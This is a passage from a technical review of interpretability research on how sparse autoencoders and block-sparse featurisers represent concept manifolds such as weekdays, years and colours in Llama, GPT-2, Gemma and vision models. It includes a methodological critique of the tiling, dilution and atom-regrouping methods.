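For the second study, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations came from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of texts. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and all types except L1 had budgets or targets of 64, 128 or 256 active atoms per token. They then ran nine sets of prompts or texts, each varying one concept, through the model.

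| Concept | Number of texts | What varies | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | About 900 | A colour's hexadecimal code | Paraboloid |
| Temperature | 150 | Degrees Fahrenheit | Line |
| Age | 99 | A person's age in years | Line |
| Geography | About 4,000 | Latitude and longitude | Hierarchical tree |
| Weekday | 420 | Day and clock time | Circle |
| Year | 199 | The year | Helix |
| Formality | 1,000 | Sentences from a study of formal writing | Line |
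| Sentence length | 5,000 | Wikipedia text | Line |
| Political leaning | Varies | Statements rewritten by GPT-5 | One continuous dimension |

They first checked that the model uses some of these shapes. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved the activation of one prompt in small steps from each average to the next. As they did, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This experiment edited the activations directly, so it supports the claim that the model uses these shapes but does not test the autoencoders.

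To test the autoencoders, Bhalla and colleagues selected atoms greedily for each concept, as in the synthetic benchmark, and recorded how the explained variance grew with the number of atoms. It rose steadily and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the embedding dimension. In the synthetic data this pattern appeared at high budgets, and they conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime. When they reconstructed the activations from more and more atoms, each atom added a nearly straight piece, and the pieces together gradually covered the whole curve.

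The published curve averages over concepts and autoencoder types. Several of the concepts are lines, which one or two atoms could represent, while the tree of places might need many. The average could level off late if the autoencoders capture temperature compactly but dilute geography heavily, or if they dilute both moderately.

A further difficulty is that the weekday prompts also vary the clock time, for which Gupta and colleagues found a separate direction. If the explained variance includes all differences among the 420 prompts, a code that captures the weekday circle perfectly would still need other atoms for the hour, and adding them would keep raising the score after the circle was complete.

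### What single atoms respond to

The behavior of individual atoms is clearest for the years. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the coefficients of each autoencoder's ten most important atoms against the year in the prompt. The coefficients rose and fell smoothly, and several atoms overlapped. In most autoencoders, some atoms responded to a particular final digit, so they were active every ten years, while others responded to a particular decade. Bhalla and colleagues compare these plots to tuning curves, which show how strongly a neuron responds to each value of a stimulus, such as the angle of an edge.

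Ten digit atoms and about twenty decade atoms could identify 199 years with two atoms active at a time, whereas a code with one atom per year would need 199 atoms. On the helix, the digit corresponds to the angle and the decade to the height. A digit atom is therefore active in a narrow range of angles along the whole length of the curve, so its receptive field is a series of separate pieces.

The ten-year rhythm may come partly from how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. The Llama 3 tokenizer breaks long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" followed by "7". The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, which here is the final digit. Atoms that respond to a final 7 might also respond to the token "7" in other contexts, but testing this would require prompts without years.

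The results for colour and sentence length were less tidy. Many atoms had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded at several separate places along the range of hues or lengths.

For the weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues mapped receptive fields by sampling points throughout the space of the first three principal components, passing each point through the autoencoder, and colouring it by its most active atom. Many of these points are unlike anything the model produces, so they scaled each dot by how well the autoencoder reconstructed it. The maps show separate regions for the days, divided by angle in TopK autoencoders and by straight cuts in L1 ones.

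A map of this kind always shows regions, even when a small group of atoms captures the manifold. The code with three perpendicular atoms reconstructs every weekday exactly. Its first atom has the largest coefficient from Sunday to Tuesday, its second on Wednesday and Thursday, and its third on Friday and Saturday. The map would therefore show three clean sectors, although all three atoms are active on every day. A separate region for each of the seven days is better evidence of tiling, because a small group would not have enough atoms to produce seven regions.

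### Calendar features in other models

An informal experiment from 2024 had already found similar atoms in GPT-2, using autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. The smallest autoencoder had one weekday atom, which was active on every day. The largest had ten, in a mixture of tiling and sharing: seven responded to a single day each, and three responded to every day. The three shared atoms may represent the weekday circle's offset from the origin, which is the same for every day, while the other seven give the position on the circle. The months split in much the same way.

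For years, by contrast, only the largest GPT-2 dictionaries had more than a few single-year atoms, and even in those, most year atoms responded to a range of years or to patterns such as the beginning and end of each decade. The single-year atoms were mostly for recent years, and the ranges were broader for earlier years. If recent years are more common in the training text, the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues would predict this within a single manifold, because an extra atom reduces the loss most where the data are dense.

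A 2026 forum post examined weekdays in Gemma-2-2b with a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder takes the activation at one layer and uses sparse features to predict the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in that layer and later ones. At layer 20 of 26, the average feature values for the seven days formed a ring in calendar order. The first version of the post reported that the days were much more distinct in the features than in the raw activations, but most of this difference disappeared when the author subtracted the overall average from both. After this correction, neighbouring days have positive cosine similarities in the features, and all other pairs have negative ones.

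This result is weak evidence about tiling. If each day had its own equally strong atom, as in strict shattering, every pair of days would have a cosine of −1/6 after centring. The positive cosines between neighbouring days therefore suggest that they share features. But the author describes computing the features as a matrix multiplication plus a bias, which seems to omit the step that sets inactive features to zero. Without that step, the ring in the activations could appear in the computed features however the sparse code divides it.

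### Agreement between autoencoders

If different autoencoders cut the same manifold into different pieces, their atoms should disagree while the geometry stays the same. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with optimal transport, a method that matches the items in one set to those in another at the lowest total cost. They compared pairs of autoencoders in three ways:

- By the directions of their atoms, the dictionaries were only weakly alike.
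- By the coefficients of their atoms on random text, the match was slightly better but still unclear.
- By the coefficients on the points of one manifold, the match was strong.

SpaDE, whose atoms are positions rather than directions, differed most from the others in the first comparison. It also explained only about 62 per cent of the variance.

The researchers conclude that the autoencoders agree on the manifolds but not on the individual features. Part of this agreement follows from accurate reconstruction, which preserves the arrangement of the days however the code is organised. The narrow data may also contribute, because a few hundred nearly identical sentences activate a small part of each dictionary, and the coefficients vary mainly with the one thing that changes between sentences. Testing equally narrow sets of prompts that do not trace out a manifold would show how much of the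 agreement comes from the geometry.

The result is a reason to interpret disagreements between dictionaries cautiously. If one dictionary has an atom for the weekend and another has separate atoms for Saturday and Sunday, both may describe the same circle correctly.

### Limits of the Llama measurements

All the evidence from Llama-3.1-8B comes from layer 19, and most of the datasets use a single sentence template. The year and age datasets have at most one prompt per value, so their points differ only in the number and form a very clean curve. Gupta and colleagues found that the words before a weekday shift its activation, so activations from ordinary text are messier. An autoencoder trained on such text also has to represent those shifts, and atoms that look redundant on templated prompts may be useful elsewhere.

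The position of the recorded token also varies. A weekday prompt ends with the day itself, but a prompt about age ends with "years old" and a full stop, so the model must already have copied the number forward. In experiments with months, Feucht and colleagues showed that the geometry at the token naming a value can differ from the geometry at the end of the prompt.

The choice of autoencoders is also unclear. Bhalla and colleagues state that they analysed only those that explain more than 85 per cent of the variance. Their table lists 25 autoencoders and is meant to mark any that miss this threshold. Nine of them score between 0.841 and 0.849, but none is marked. A strict cut-off would leave 16 and remove every TopK and BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 atoms. The nine are so close to the threshold that including them would hardly change the average quality.

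Two other patterns in the table are the opposite of what fully trained autoencoders should show. TopK autoencoders with twice as many atoms explain slightly less variance, 0.848 against 0.861 at a budget of 128. Among the larger L1 autoencoders, the one with the strongest sparsity penalty explains the most variance, 0.961, against 0.867 for the one with the weakest. Some of these dictionaries may therefore not have reached their best solution, and part of the dilution could come from incomplete training.

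### Massive activations

Another weakness of the threshold is that explained variance can depend almost entirely on one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to massive activations, which are extremely large values that early layers write into a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. The activations at these tokens are so far from all the others that the first principal component mainly separates the two groups.

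If this component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction $U$ is a weighted average:

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}} .$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{rest}}$, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside that component, is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction of the total variance, where $w_1$ is the first component's share of the total. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that $w_1$ was 96.7 per cent. Their TopK autoencoders explained 99.2 per cent of the total variance but only 74.5 per cent of the variance outside the first component.

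The effect on Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoders is probably smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B the massive values occur mainly at the first position, and when Delisle and Tan left that position out, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 per cent. Their texts averaged about 70 tokens, whereas Bhalla and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, in which first positions are almost 60 times rarer. If nothing else differed, the first component would hold roughly a third of the variance, and an autoencoder at the 85 per cent threshold would explain about 77 per cent of the rest. This rough estimate suggests that the threshold is less demanding than it looks.

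This problem should have little effect on the manifold measurements. They use the last token of each prompt, never the first, so the massive direction hardly varies within a dataset and cannot dominate its variance. The atoms that represent this direction in Llama are active almost only at the first position, so they would not appear among the atoms for weekdays or years. Delisle and Tan did not repeat the manifold experiments, so nobody has tested this directly.

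Delisle and Tan also found an unusually simple case of dilution. A single atom could represent the massive direction, yet a typical TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 with a budget of 64 used 65 atoms that were each partly aligned with it. On the tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active atoms belonged to this group, and their components in other directions cancelled out. Delisle and Tan call these atoms tiles, but the pattern is dilution rather than shattering because the atoms are active on the same tokens.

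The number of atoms depended more on the budget than on the size of the dictionary. It was 35 at a budget of 32 and about 70 at a budget of 128, but it stayed near 65 when the researchers halved or doubled the dictionary size. They attribute the pattern to the TopK rule, which does not penalize large coefficients that cancel each other. The result agrees with the synthetic benchmark, where high budgets also led to redundant atoms, and it shows that an autoencoder can spread a concept across many atoms even when the concept is not curved.

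When the researchers started training with one atom already pointing along the massive direction, the number of partly aligned atoms fell from 65 to one. The autoencoder then reconstructed the remaining variance slightly worse, leaving 16.5 per cent unexplained instead of 14.9 per cent. A more compact dictionary was therefore possible, but training did not produce it without this starting point, and it had no advantage in reconstruction error.

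## Regrouping the atoms that share a manifold

When an autoencoder spreads the weekdays over many atoms, nothing in the dictionary marks those atoms as a group. Researchers have looked for such groups by comparing either the directions of the atoms or the inputs that activate them.

### Clustering atoms by direction

Engels and colleagues reasoned that if many atoms tile a plane, neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, while atoms for unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. Their procedure has three steps:

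1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of atoms and divide the atoms into clusters.
2. Encode a large sample of activations, set the coefficients of all atoms outside one cluster to zero, and decode. Skip any activation for which no atom in the cluster is active.
3. Project the reconstructions onto their principal components, then either look for shapes such as circles or score the projections with the separability and mixture indices.

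They tested the method on artificial ten-dimensional data, where each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an autoencoder with 64 atoms, and every atom still in use lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. When they asked for two clusters, the procedure recovered both circles almost perfectly. This was an easy case, because they knew how many clusters to ask for and no data point combined the two circles.

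For GPT-2, they used a public autoencoder with roughly 25,000 atoms at layer 7, divided the atoms into 1,000 clusters and looked at about 500 of them. The most interesting were the circles of weekdays, months and twentieth-century years. Their own autoencoder for Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering algorithm, so they linked each atom to the two atoms most similar to it, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 atoms. They inspected about 2,000 and found the weekdays and months again, but nothing else that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also contained extra points in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

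Engels and colleagues found only five circles in about 2,500 inspected clusters. They suggest this may be because they failed to interpret some clusters, most manifolds need more than two dimensions, the clustering is too weak, or few such features exist.

Geometry gives some reason to doubt the clustering. On a weekday circle of radius 1 whose centre is √2 from the origin, if seven atoms each point at one day, neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.87, so a threshold of 0.5 links them into a ring. The three perpendicular atoms that capture the same circle have cosines of zero, so no positive threshold would link them. A threshold of 0.5 would also miss some tilings, because on a circle around the origin, evenly spaced neighbours reach that cosine only when there are at least six atoms.

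### Fitting couplings between atoms

Bhalla and colleagues ignore directions and group atoms by when they are active:

1. Replace each coefficient with $s_i = +1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it is not.
2. Fit an Ising model to these patterns. This is a model from the physics of magnets that describes how pairs of two-state units influence each other.
3. Group the atoms with Louvain community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups with stronger links inside them than chance would produce. The strength of a link is the absolute value of the coupling.
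4. Apply principal component analysis to each group's codes and look for a sharp drop after the first few components, which would indicate a low-dimensional structure.

The Ising model assigns each pattern the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ reflects how often atom $i$ is active overall. With all other atoms held fixed, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if atoms $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

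Computing the exact probability would require a sum over all $2^c$ patterns of $c$ atoms. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies together the probability of each atom's state given the states of all the others:

$$p(s_i = +1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2h_i - 2\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}s_j\big)} .$$

Each atom thus gets its own logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with the other atoms as predictors. The researchers constrain the couplings to be symmetric ($J_{ij} = J_{ji}$). They regularise the fit to limit the couplings, and choose the regularisation strength with a criterion that balances accuracy against the number of non-zero couplings.

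### Direct and indirect association

Two atoms can fire together because they represent the same manifold or because both respond to something else. If the Ising model is correct and every firing pattern has positive probability, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when atoms $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others.

A made-up example with four atoms and 3,001 short texts shows the difference this makes. One atom responds to Tuesday, one to Thursday, one to timetables and one to clock times.

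| Texts | Both weekday atoms active | Only Tuesday | Only Thursday | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with the timetable atom active | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,701 others | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 |

The clock-time atom is active on 60 per cent of the timetable texts and 4 per cent of the others, whatever the weekday atoms do. With the other atoms held fixed, the coupling between two atoms is

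$$J = \tfrac14 \ln \frac{n_{\text{both}}\; n_{\text{neither}}}{n_{\text{only first}}\; n_{\text{only second}}} .$$

For Tuesday and Thursday, this gives $\tfrac14\ln(50\cdot 50/100^2) = -0.35$ in the timetable texts and the same value in the others. The remaining pairs work out as follows:

| Pair | Texts with both | Expected by chance | Correlation | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Thursday | 51 | 21 | 0.13 | −0.35 |
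| Tuesday and clock time | 94 | 24 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Tuesday and timetable | 150 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Clock time and timetable | 180 | 29 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The Tuesday atom is more strongly correlated with clock times than with Thursday, but it is more strongly coupled to Thursday. Timetables fully explain why the Tuesday and clock-time atoms fire together, so their coupling is zero. The two weekday atoms also fire together more often than chance, but only because timetables activate both. Whether or not the text is a timetable, each makes the other less likely to fire, as expected of two atoms that tile the same circle.

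The example also shows two weaknesses. First, a coupling indicates direct dependence, and a shared manifold is only one possible cause of that. The strongest coupling here is between Tuesday and timetables, although a timetable is not a point on the weekday circle, and Louvain would put all four atoms in one group. Second, the couplings depend on which atoms are in the model. If the fit includes only the two weekday atoms, their coupling changes from −0.35 to +0.29, because the model no longer accounts for timetables.

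### Signed cohesion

Bhalla and colleagues use the signs of the couplings to identify how a group of atoms represents its manifold. For a group $G$, the signed cohesion is the average sign over all pairs:

$$\rho(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{|G|}{2}} \sum_{a<b,\;\; a,b\in G} \mathrm{sign}(J_{ab}).$$

It ranges from −1, when every pair excludes each other, to +1, when every pair tends to fire together. For a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and a manifold with embedding dimension $k$, the three signatures are:

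| Regime | Size of the group | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | $\rho \ge \tau$ |
| Shattering | Much larger than $k$ | $\rho \le -\tau$ |
| Dilution | Much larger than $k$ | between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ |

In the diluted code with 20 atoms around a circle, each atom is active on half of the circle. Of the 190 pairs of atoms, 80 overlap more than chance predicts, 90 overlap less, and 20 overlap as much as chance predicts. If the couplings had the same signs as these overlaps, the signed cohesion would be −0.05, which counts as dilution under almost any threshold.

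Bhalla and colleagues report mixed signs within groups in Llama-3.1-8B and count this as further evidence of dilution. But regularisation can also move the score toward zero, because a coupling of exactly zero adds nothing to the sum while its pair still counts in the denominator. If 20 atoms all exclude one another but the fit retains only 60 of the 190 negative couplings, the score is −0.32 instead of −1. With a threshold of 0.5, this shattered group would count as diluted.

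The check on principal components has the opposite bias. If each of seven atoms fires for a different day, the codes for the days are seven equally distant points, and the variance is divided equally among six components. The variance doesn't drop after the second or third component, so a perfectly shattered circle would fail the check. In the diluted code with 20 atoms, two components hold about 84 per cent of the variance, so the circle would pass. Applying the check to the decoded reconstructions instead of the codes would avoid this problem, because the seven reconstructions still lie on a flat circle.

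### Comparing the measures of similarity

Engels and colleagues expect atoms on the same manifold to point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that they need not, since atoms that span a subspace may be perpendicular and tiles of adjacent regions may also differ in direction. To test this, they compared five measures on atoms from the colour, weekday and temperature manifolds:

- cosine similarity between atoms;
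- conditional co-activation, the probability that one atom is active given that another is;
- the correlation between the sizes of the coefficients;
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two atoms fire together with how often they would by chance;
- Ising couplings.

They plotted the similarities between all the atoms and looked for three separate blocks, one per manifold. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation gave the clearest blocks, while cosine similarity and correlation did not recover the three blocks.

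The test was small, with three atoms per manifold, so only nine of the 36 pairs shared a manifold. The researchers also chose the atoms using labelled data, which avoids the harder problem of finding nine relevant atoms among tens of thousands. Their selection method may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage, because it is greedy and rarely picks an atom that points almost the same way as an earlier one.

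The conditional co-activation probability is close to zero for tiles that exclude each other, so it could not group them. Since it succeeded here, the selected atoms probably fired together often, which fits dilution better than shattering. The test therefore gives little evidence for the main advantage of couplings, which is that they can link atoms that never fire together.

The directions of atoms can be related to how often they fire together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) clustered atoms by five measures of co-occurrence and compared the results with clusters based on cosine similarity. All five measures revealed a region of the dictionary devoted to code and mathematics. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on-or-off variables, best predicted the spatial arrangement of the atoms. At this coarse scale, atoms that fire together tend to lie near each other,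 but a region for all of mathematics is far larger than one manifold.

Engels and colleagues suggest comparing two atoms by their cosine or their Jaccard similarity, whichever is larger. The Jaccard similarity is the fraction of inputs activating at least one of the atoms that activate both. This would cover the two simplest cases, since the three perpendicular weekday atoms have a high Jaccard similarity because they fire together, and the seven single-day atoms have high cosines with their neighbours. Nobody has reported testing the combination on known manifolds.

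Once a group is known, its geometry can be plotted in several ways. Engels and colleagues decode the group's coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with using the coefficients as coordinates and with projecting the original activations onto the subspace the atoms span. For weekdays and colours, the projection came closest to the shape in the activations. A projection does not depend on which atoms the encoder switched on, so it can show the whole circle even if the encoder uses the atoms only on parts of it. But it also includes anything other concepts contribute to the same subspace.

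### Manifolds found without labels

Bhalla and colleagues applied the full procedure to a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 atoms, an average of 64 of them active per token. The atoms for temperature, colours and political leaning formed separate groups with coherent geometry. The procedure used no labels for these concepts, so this result is better evidence than the comparison of nine atoms.

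It also produced a manifold they had not been looking for, related to uncertainty in scientific text, that follows the degree of measurement error and imprecision. They present it as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. They report no steering experiment for this manifold, so it is unknown whether the model uses it.

These examples do not show how often the procedure works. Engels and colleagues give the number of clusters they inspected, but Bhalla and colleagues do not say how many groups they found or how many passed the final check. The weekdays, one of the three test cases for the similarity measures, are not among the manifolds they name as recovered.

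The researchers call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". They expect capture and shattering to produce well-defined groups, because the couplings within a group are consistently positive or consistently negative. Dilution, the regime they observed in Llama-3.1-8B, does not produce such groups. In the synthetic benchmark, too large a budget split the atoms of a single manifold into several groups.

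Atoms with mixed selectivity are also difficult to group because Louvain assigns each atom to exactly one group. An atom that responds to both a final digit 7 in years and the number 7 elsewhere can't be in a group for each. Goodfire reports "clear success" with the procedure but does not consider regrouping atoms after training the most efficient approach. It is developing autoencoders designed to find manifolds directly.

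### Rare atoms, fixed budgets and cost

Mutual exclusion is hard to detect between atoms that rarely fire. Suppose two weekday atoms are each active on one token in 10,000. If they fired independently, they would fire together an average of 0.01 times in a million tokens, so never seeing them together is hardly any evidence that they exclude each other. Looking only at tokens where a broader atom fires can help. If a calendar atom is active on one token in 1,000, and each weekday atom fires on a tenth of those, we would expect ten joint firings by chance in the same million tokens, so seeing none would be strong evidence of exclusion. A shattered manifold may therefore be detectable only if the dictionary also has an atom for its general topic.

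A TopK autoencoder that always uses exactly $k$ atoms can activate one only if another drops out, so even atoms that represent unrelated things can be negatively correlated. If all $c$ atoms are equally likely to be chosen, each pair has a correlation of $-1/(c-1)$, which is negligible for 32,768 atoms. The effect is larger for narrow sets of prompts. If the same atoms always take 60 of the 64 places and 20 others compete for the remaining four, the correlation between any two of the 20 is about −0.05.

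TopK also violates the theory's requirement that every pattern of active atoms be possible. Adding the same number to every coupling doesn't change the relative probabilities of patterns with exactly $k$ active atoms, so these probabilities cannot determine the sign of any one coupling. But making all the couplings more negative improves the fit, because it keeps the number of active atoms close to $k$, and only the regularisation limits how far this goes. TopK can therefore make signed cohesion too low. BatchTopK, which Bhalla and colleagues used for Llama, fixes only the average number of active atoms and largely avoids this problem.

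A dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million couplings, one for each pair of atoms, and a dictionary of 65,536 has about 2.1 billion. Storing the smaller matrix in full takes 4.3 gigabytes in single precision, and the optimiser keeps several arrays of that size. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) describes a test of a related method on simulated networks of 100 neurons, which have only 9,900 couplings. Current hardware can handle the full calculation for a dictionary, so the shortage of data on rare pairs is probably the more serious obstacle. Fitting only some of the atoms would take less computation, but leaving out a shared context can reverse the sign of a coupling, as the timetable example shows.

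*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation to group atoms, and then uses the groups to characterise training data. The researchers computed the mutual information between the on-or-off states of each pair of atoms and scaled it by how variable the two atoms are. They kept the top 1 per cent of pairs, applied Leiden, a refinement of the Louvain algorithm, and discarded groups with fewer than four atoms, which left 814 groups. The method needs only counts of how often atoms fire alone and together, but it cannot distinguish direct from indirect association, so in the four-atom example it would link Tuesday to clock times.

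### Searching for loops automatically

Looking through thousands of plots is slow, and a plot of two or three components can miss a shape that lies in other components. Setlur's *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* replaced visual inspection with a topological test for loops. Setlur clustered the atoms of a GPT-2 autoencoder by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from each cluster, and kept the first 20 principal components.

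Persistent homology then links every pair of points closer than some distance $r$ and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked. As $r$ grows, a ring of points first forms a loop, and later the triangles fill the hole. A loop that survives over a wide range of distances probably reflects the shape of the data, while one that survives over a narrow range may be noise. Setlur measured how strongly one loop dominates using two "ring scores", one based on the length of this range and the other on the ratio between its ends.

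The method did not recover the weekdays, months or years. One cluster scored highly on both measures, but its atoms mostly responded to the beginnings of truncated texts, and its plots showed several small loops instead of one large one. Setlur's nominal p-values compare each cluster's score with the other clusters' scores, so some clusters must appear significant even if none contains a real loop.

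He suspects that a sample of one million tokens was too small, or that a ready-made autoencoder was unsuitable. The second explanation is less convincing because Engels and colleagues also used a public autoencoder for GPT-2. Enough weak activations may also have hidden the loop. If the feature varies in strength, the weekday circle becomes a cone, and a cone that includes its tip has no hole. Rescaling every reconstruction to the same length before the test might prevent this.

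A long-lived loop does not show that there are points between the days, because seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1 also produce a loop that appears at a distance of 0.87 and lasts until 1.95. Setlur notes that the test would miss manifolds without loops, which would include the lines that Bhalla and colleagues found for temperature and age. His ring scores measure how much a single loop dominates, so a torus, which has two loops, could score too low.

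## Dictionaries whose units have several dimensions

Regrouping is meant to repair a dictionary after training has divided a manifold among its atoms. The alternative is to change the dictionary's unit so that one unit can represent a whole manifold. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) does this with blocks of atoms. The paper comes from Goodfire, like the study of Llama-3.1-8B, and starts from the same additive mixture of manifolds.

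### Blocks of atoms

A block-sparse featuriser (a featuriser is any method that breaks activations into features) divides its atoms into $G$ blocks of $b$ atoms each. Block $g$ has a list of $b$ coefficients, $z_g$, and a matrix $D_g$ whose rows are its atoms. The reconstruction adds up the blocks:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g .$$

The encoder has no ReLU, so coefficients can be negative and a block can represent every point in the span of its atoms. Sparsity applies to the norm $\lVert z_g \rVert$, the square root of the sum of the block's squared coefficients. Once a block is active, all its coefficients can vary freely. The norm is the natural choice because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Rotating the atoms and adjusting the coefficients to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the norm.

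Fel and colleagues built three versions:

- The vanilla version computes $xW$ plus a bias, keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero. The encoder and decoder are separate.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way but keeps the atoms within each block perpendicular and of length one. Its encoder is the transpose of the decoder, multiplied by one learned number.
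- The group lasso version shrinks every block's norm by a learned threshold and sets a block to zero if its norm is below the threshold.

All three minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert r - z'D\rVert^2 ,$$

where only the group lasso version uses the middle term. In the last term, $r$ is the error that the selected blocks leave and $z'$ is the code of the next $k$ blocks by norm. It trains these runners-up to explain what the selected blocks missed.

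Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from an assumption about the data. Each block is inactive with probability $1-\pi$, and otherwise its coefficients are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. If the activation is the sum of the blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - zD\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\!\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V\Big).$$

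The position within the ball drops out because all positions are equally likely. The derivation also assumes that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of $b$ dimensions, a stronger condition than low intrinsic dimension.

### The weekday circle in one block

The weekday circle of radius 1 has its centre √2 from the origin, which lies outside the circle's plane. The circle and the origin together span three dimensions, so one block of three perpendicular atoms can represent the circle. The table compares this block with the single-atom codes. The penalty is the sum of the coefficients for single atoms and the norm for the block.

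| Code | Active units | Penalty at a weekday | Penalty midway between days | Squared error midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three spanning atoms | 3 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Seven atoms, nearest only | 1 | 1.73 | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| One block of three atoms | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |

The block has the lowest penalty that any exact code can have. With perpendicular atoms of length one in each block, the triangle inequality gives

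$$\lVert x\rVert \le \sum_g \lVert z_g D_g\rVert = \sum_g \lVert z_g\rVert ,$$

and a single block that contains $x$ reaches this minimum wherever $x$ lies on the circle. Splitting the circle among seven blocks would not lower the penalty and would use up six blocks that could represent other concepts. In the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, the circle would behave like an ordinary concept, since one unit brings its loss to the minimum and further units add nothing.

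The incentive to tile returns when the block size $b$ is too small. A plane through the origin meets this circle in at most two points, so a block of two atoms can represent at most two weekdays exactly. Four such blocks could cover the seven days with one active at a time, whereas spanning the circle would take two blocks, both active for every weekday.

A block that is too large has the opposite problem, because it can mix two concepts. Suppose a block has six atoms, and the weekdays and the months each span three dimensions. If the two often occur together, putting both in one block requires one active block each time instead of two, so the loss favours the mixed block. The separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues could help detect such blocks.

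### Recovering known manifolds

Fel and colleagues first tested blocks on artificial data with 128 concepts in 128 dimensions. Half of the concepts were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of four concepts. The concepts had about 237 embedding dimensions in total, more than the 128 available, so the test involved real superposition, unlike the earlier benchmark of Bhalla and colleagues.

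For each concept, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the concept's presence and measured how much of the concept's variance that block reconstructed. For the standard TopK autoencoder, they used as many atoms as the concept has embedding dimensions.

| Method | Average $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
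| Standard TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |

The gap is large, but the data follow exactly the model that block sparsity assumes. The vanilla version also did best with four active blocks of four atoms, which matches the number of active concepts and gives each block enough atoms to represent any of the shapes. The result shows that training can find the right blocks when they exist, which the recovery theorem for ordinary dictionaries assumes. It can't show that a language model's concepts have this form.

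### Results on vision models

The best example of a reunited manifold comes from the image classifier InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation, and standard autoencoders divided the orientations among even more atoms. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featuriser with 16 atoms per block and found one block that was active at every orientation.

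As the orientation turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed curve that is not a flat circle. A loop that goes round once per turn accounts for 59 per cent of the variance, and loops that go round two and three times account for 18 and 12 per cent. To check that the method had not created these extra loops, the researchers passed a pure circle with matching noise through the same block. The second and third loops then accounted for only 0.04 per cent each. This is good evidence for the bending through further dimensions that Olah suspected, and a two-dimensional block would therefore fit the concept poorly even though it has just one intrinsic coordinate.

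Most of the measurements use DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, which divides each image into patches and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each patch. The researchers trained 288 featurisers on these activations, with blocks of 1 to 32 atoms. Featurisers with one-atom blocks serve as the standard autoencoders, although their coefficients can be negative.

The block autoencoder reconstructed activations better than the standard autoencoder at the same $k$, but its $k$ counts blocks, so its code has more coefficients. With $k = 64$ and four atoms per block, the code has 256 coefficients, against 64 for the standard autoencoder. To compare the two more fairly, Fel and colleagues estimated the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy. The total includes the list of active blocks, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

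Grouping atoms into blocks saves bits mainly in recording which atoms are active. Specifying which 64 of 32,768 separate atoms are active takes about 664 bits. If the same atoms form 8,192 blocks of four, specifying 16 active blocks takes about 164 bits. This helps only if the atoms in a block are useful together, because otherwise the code uses bits on coefficients that reduce the error very little.

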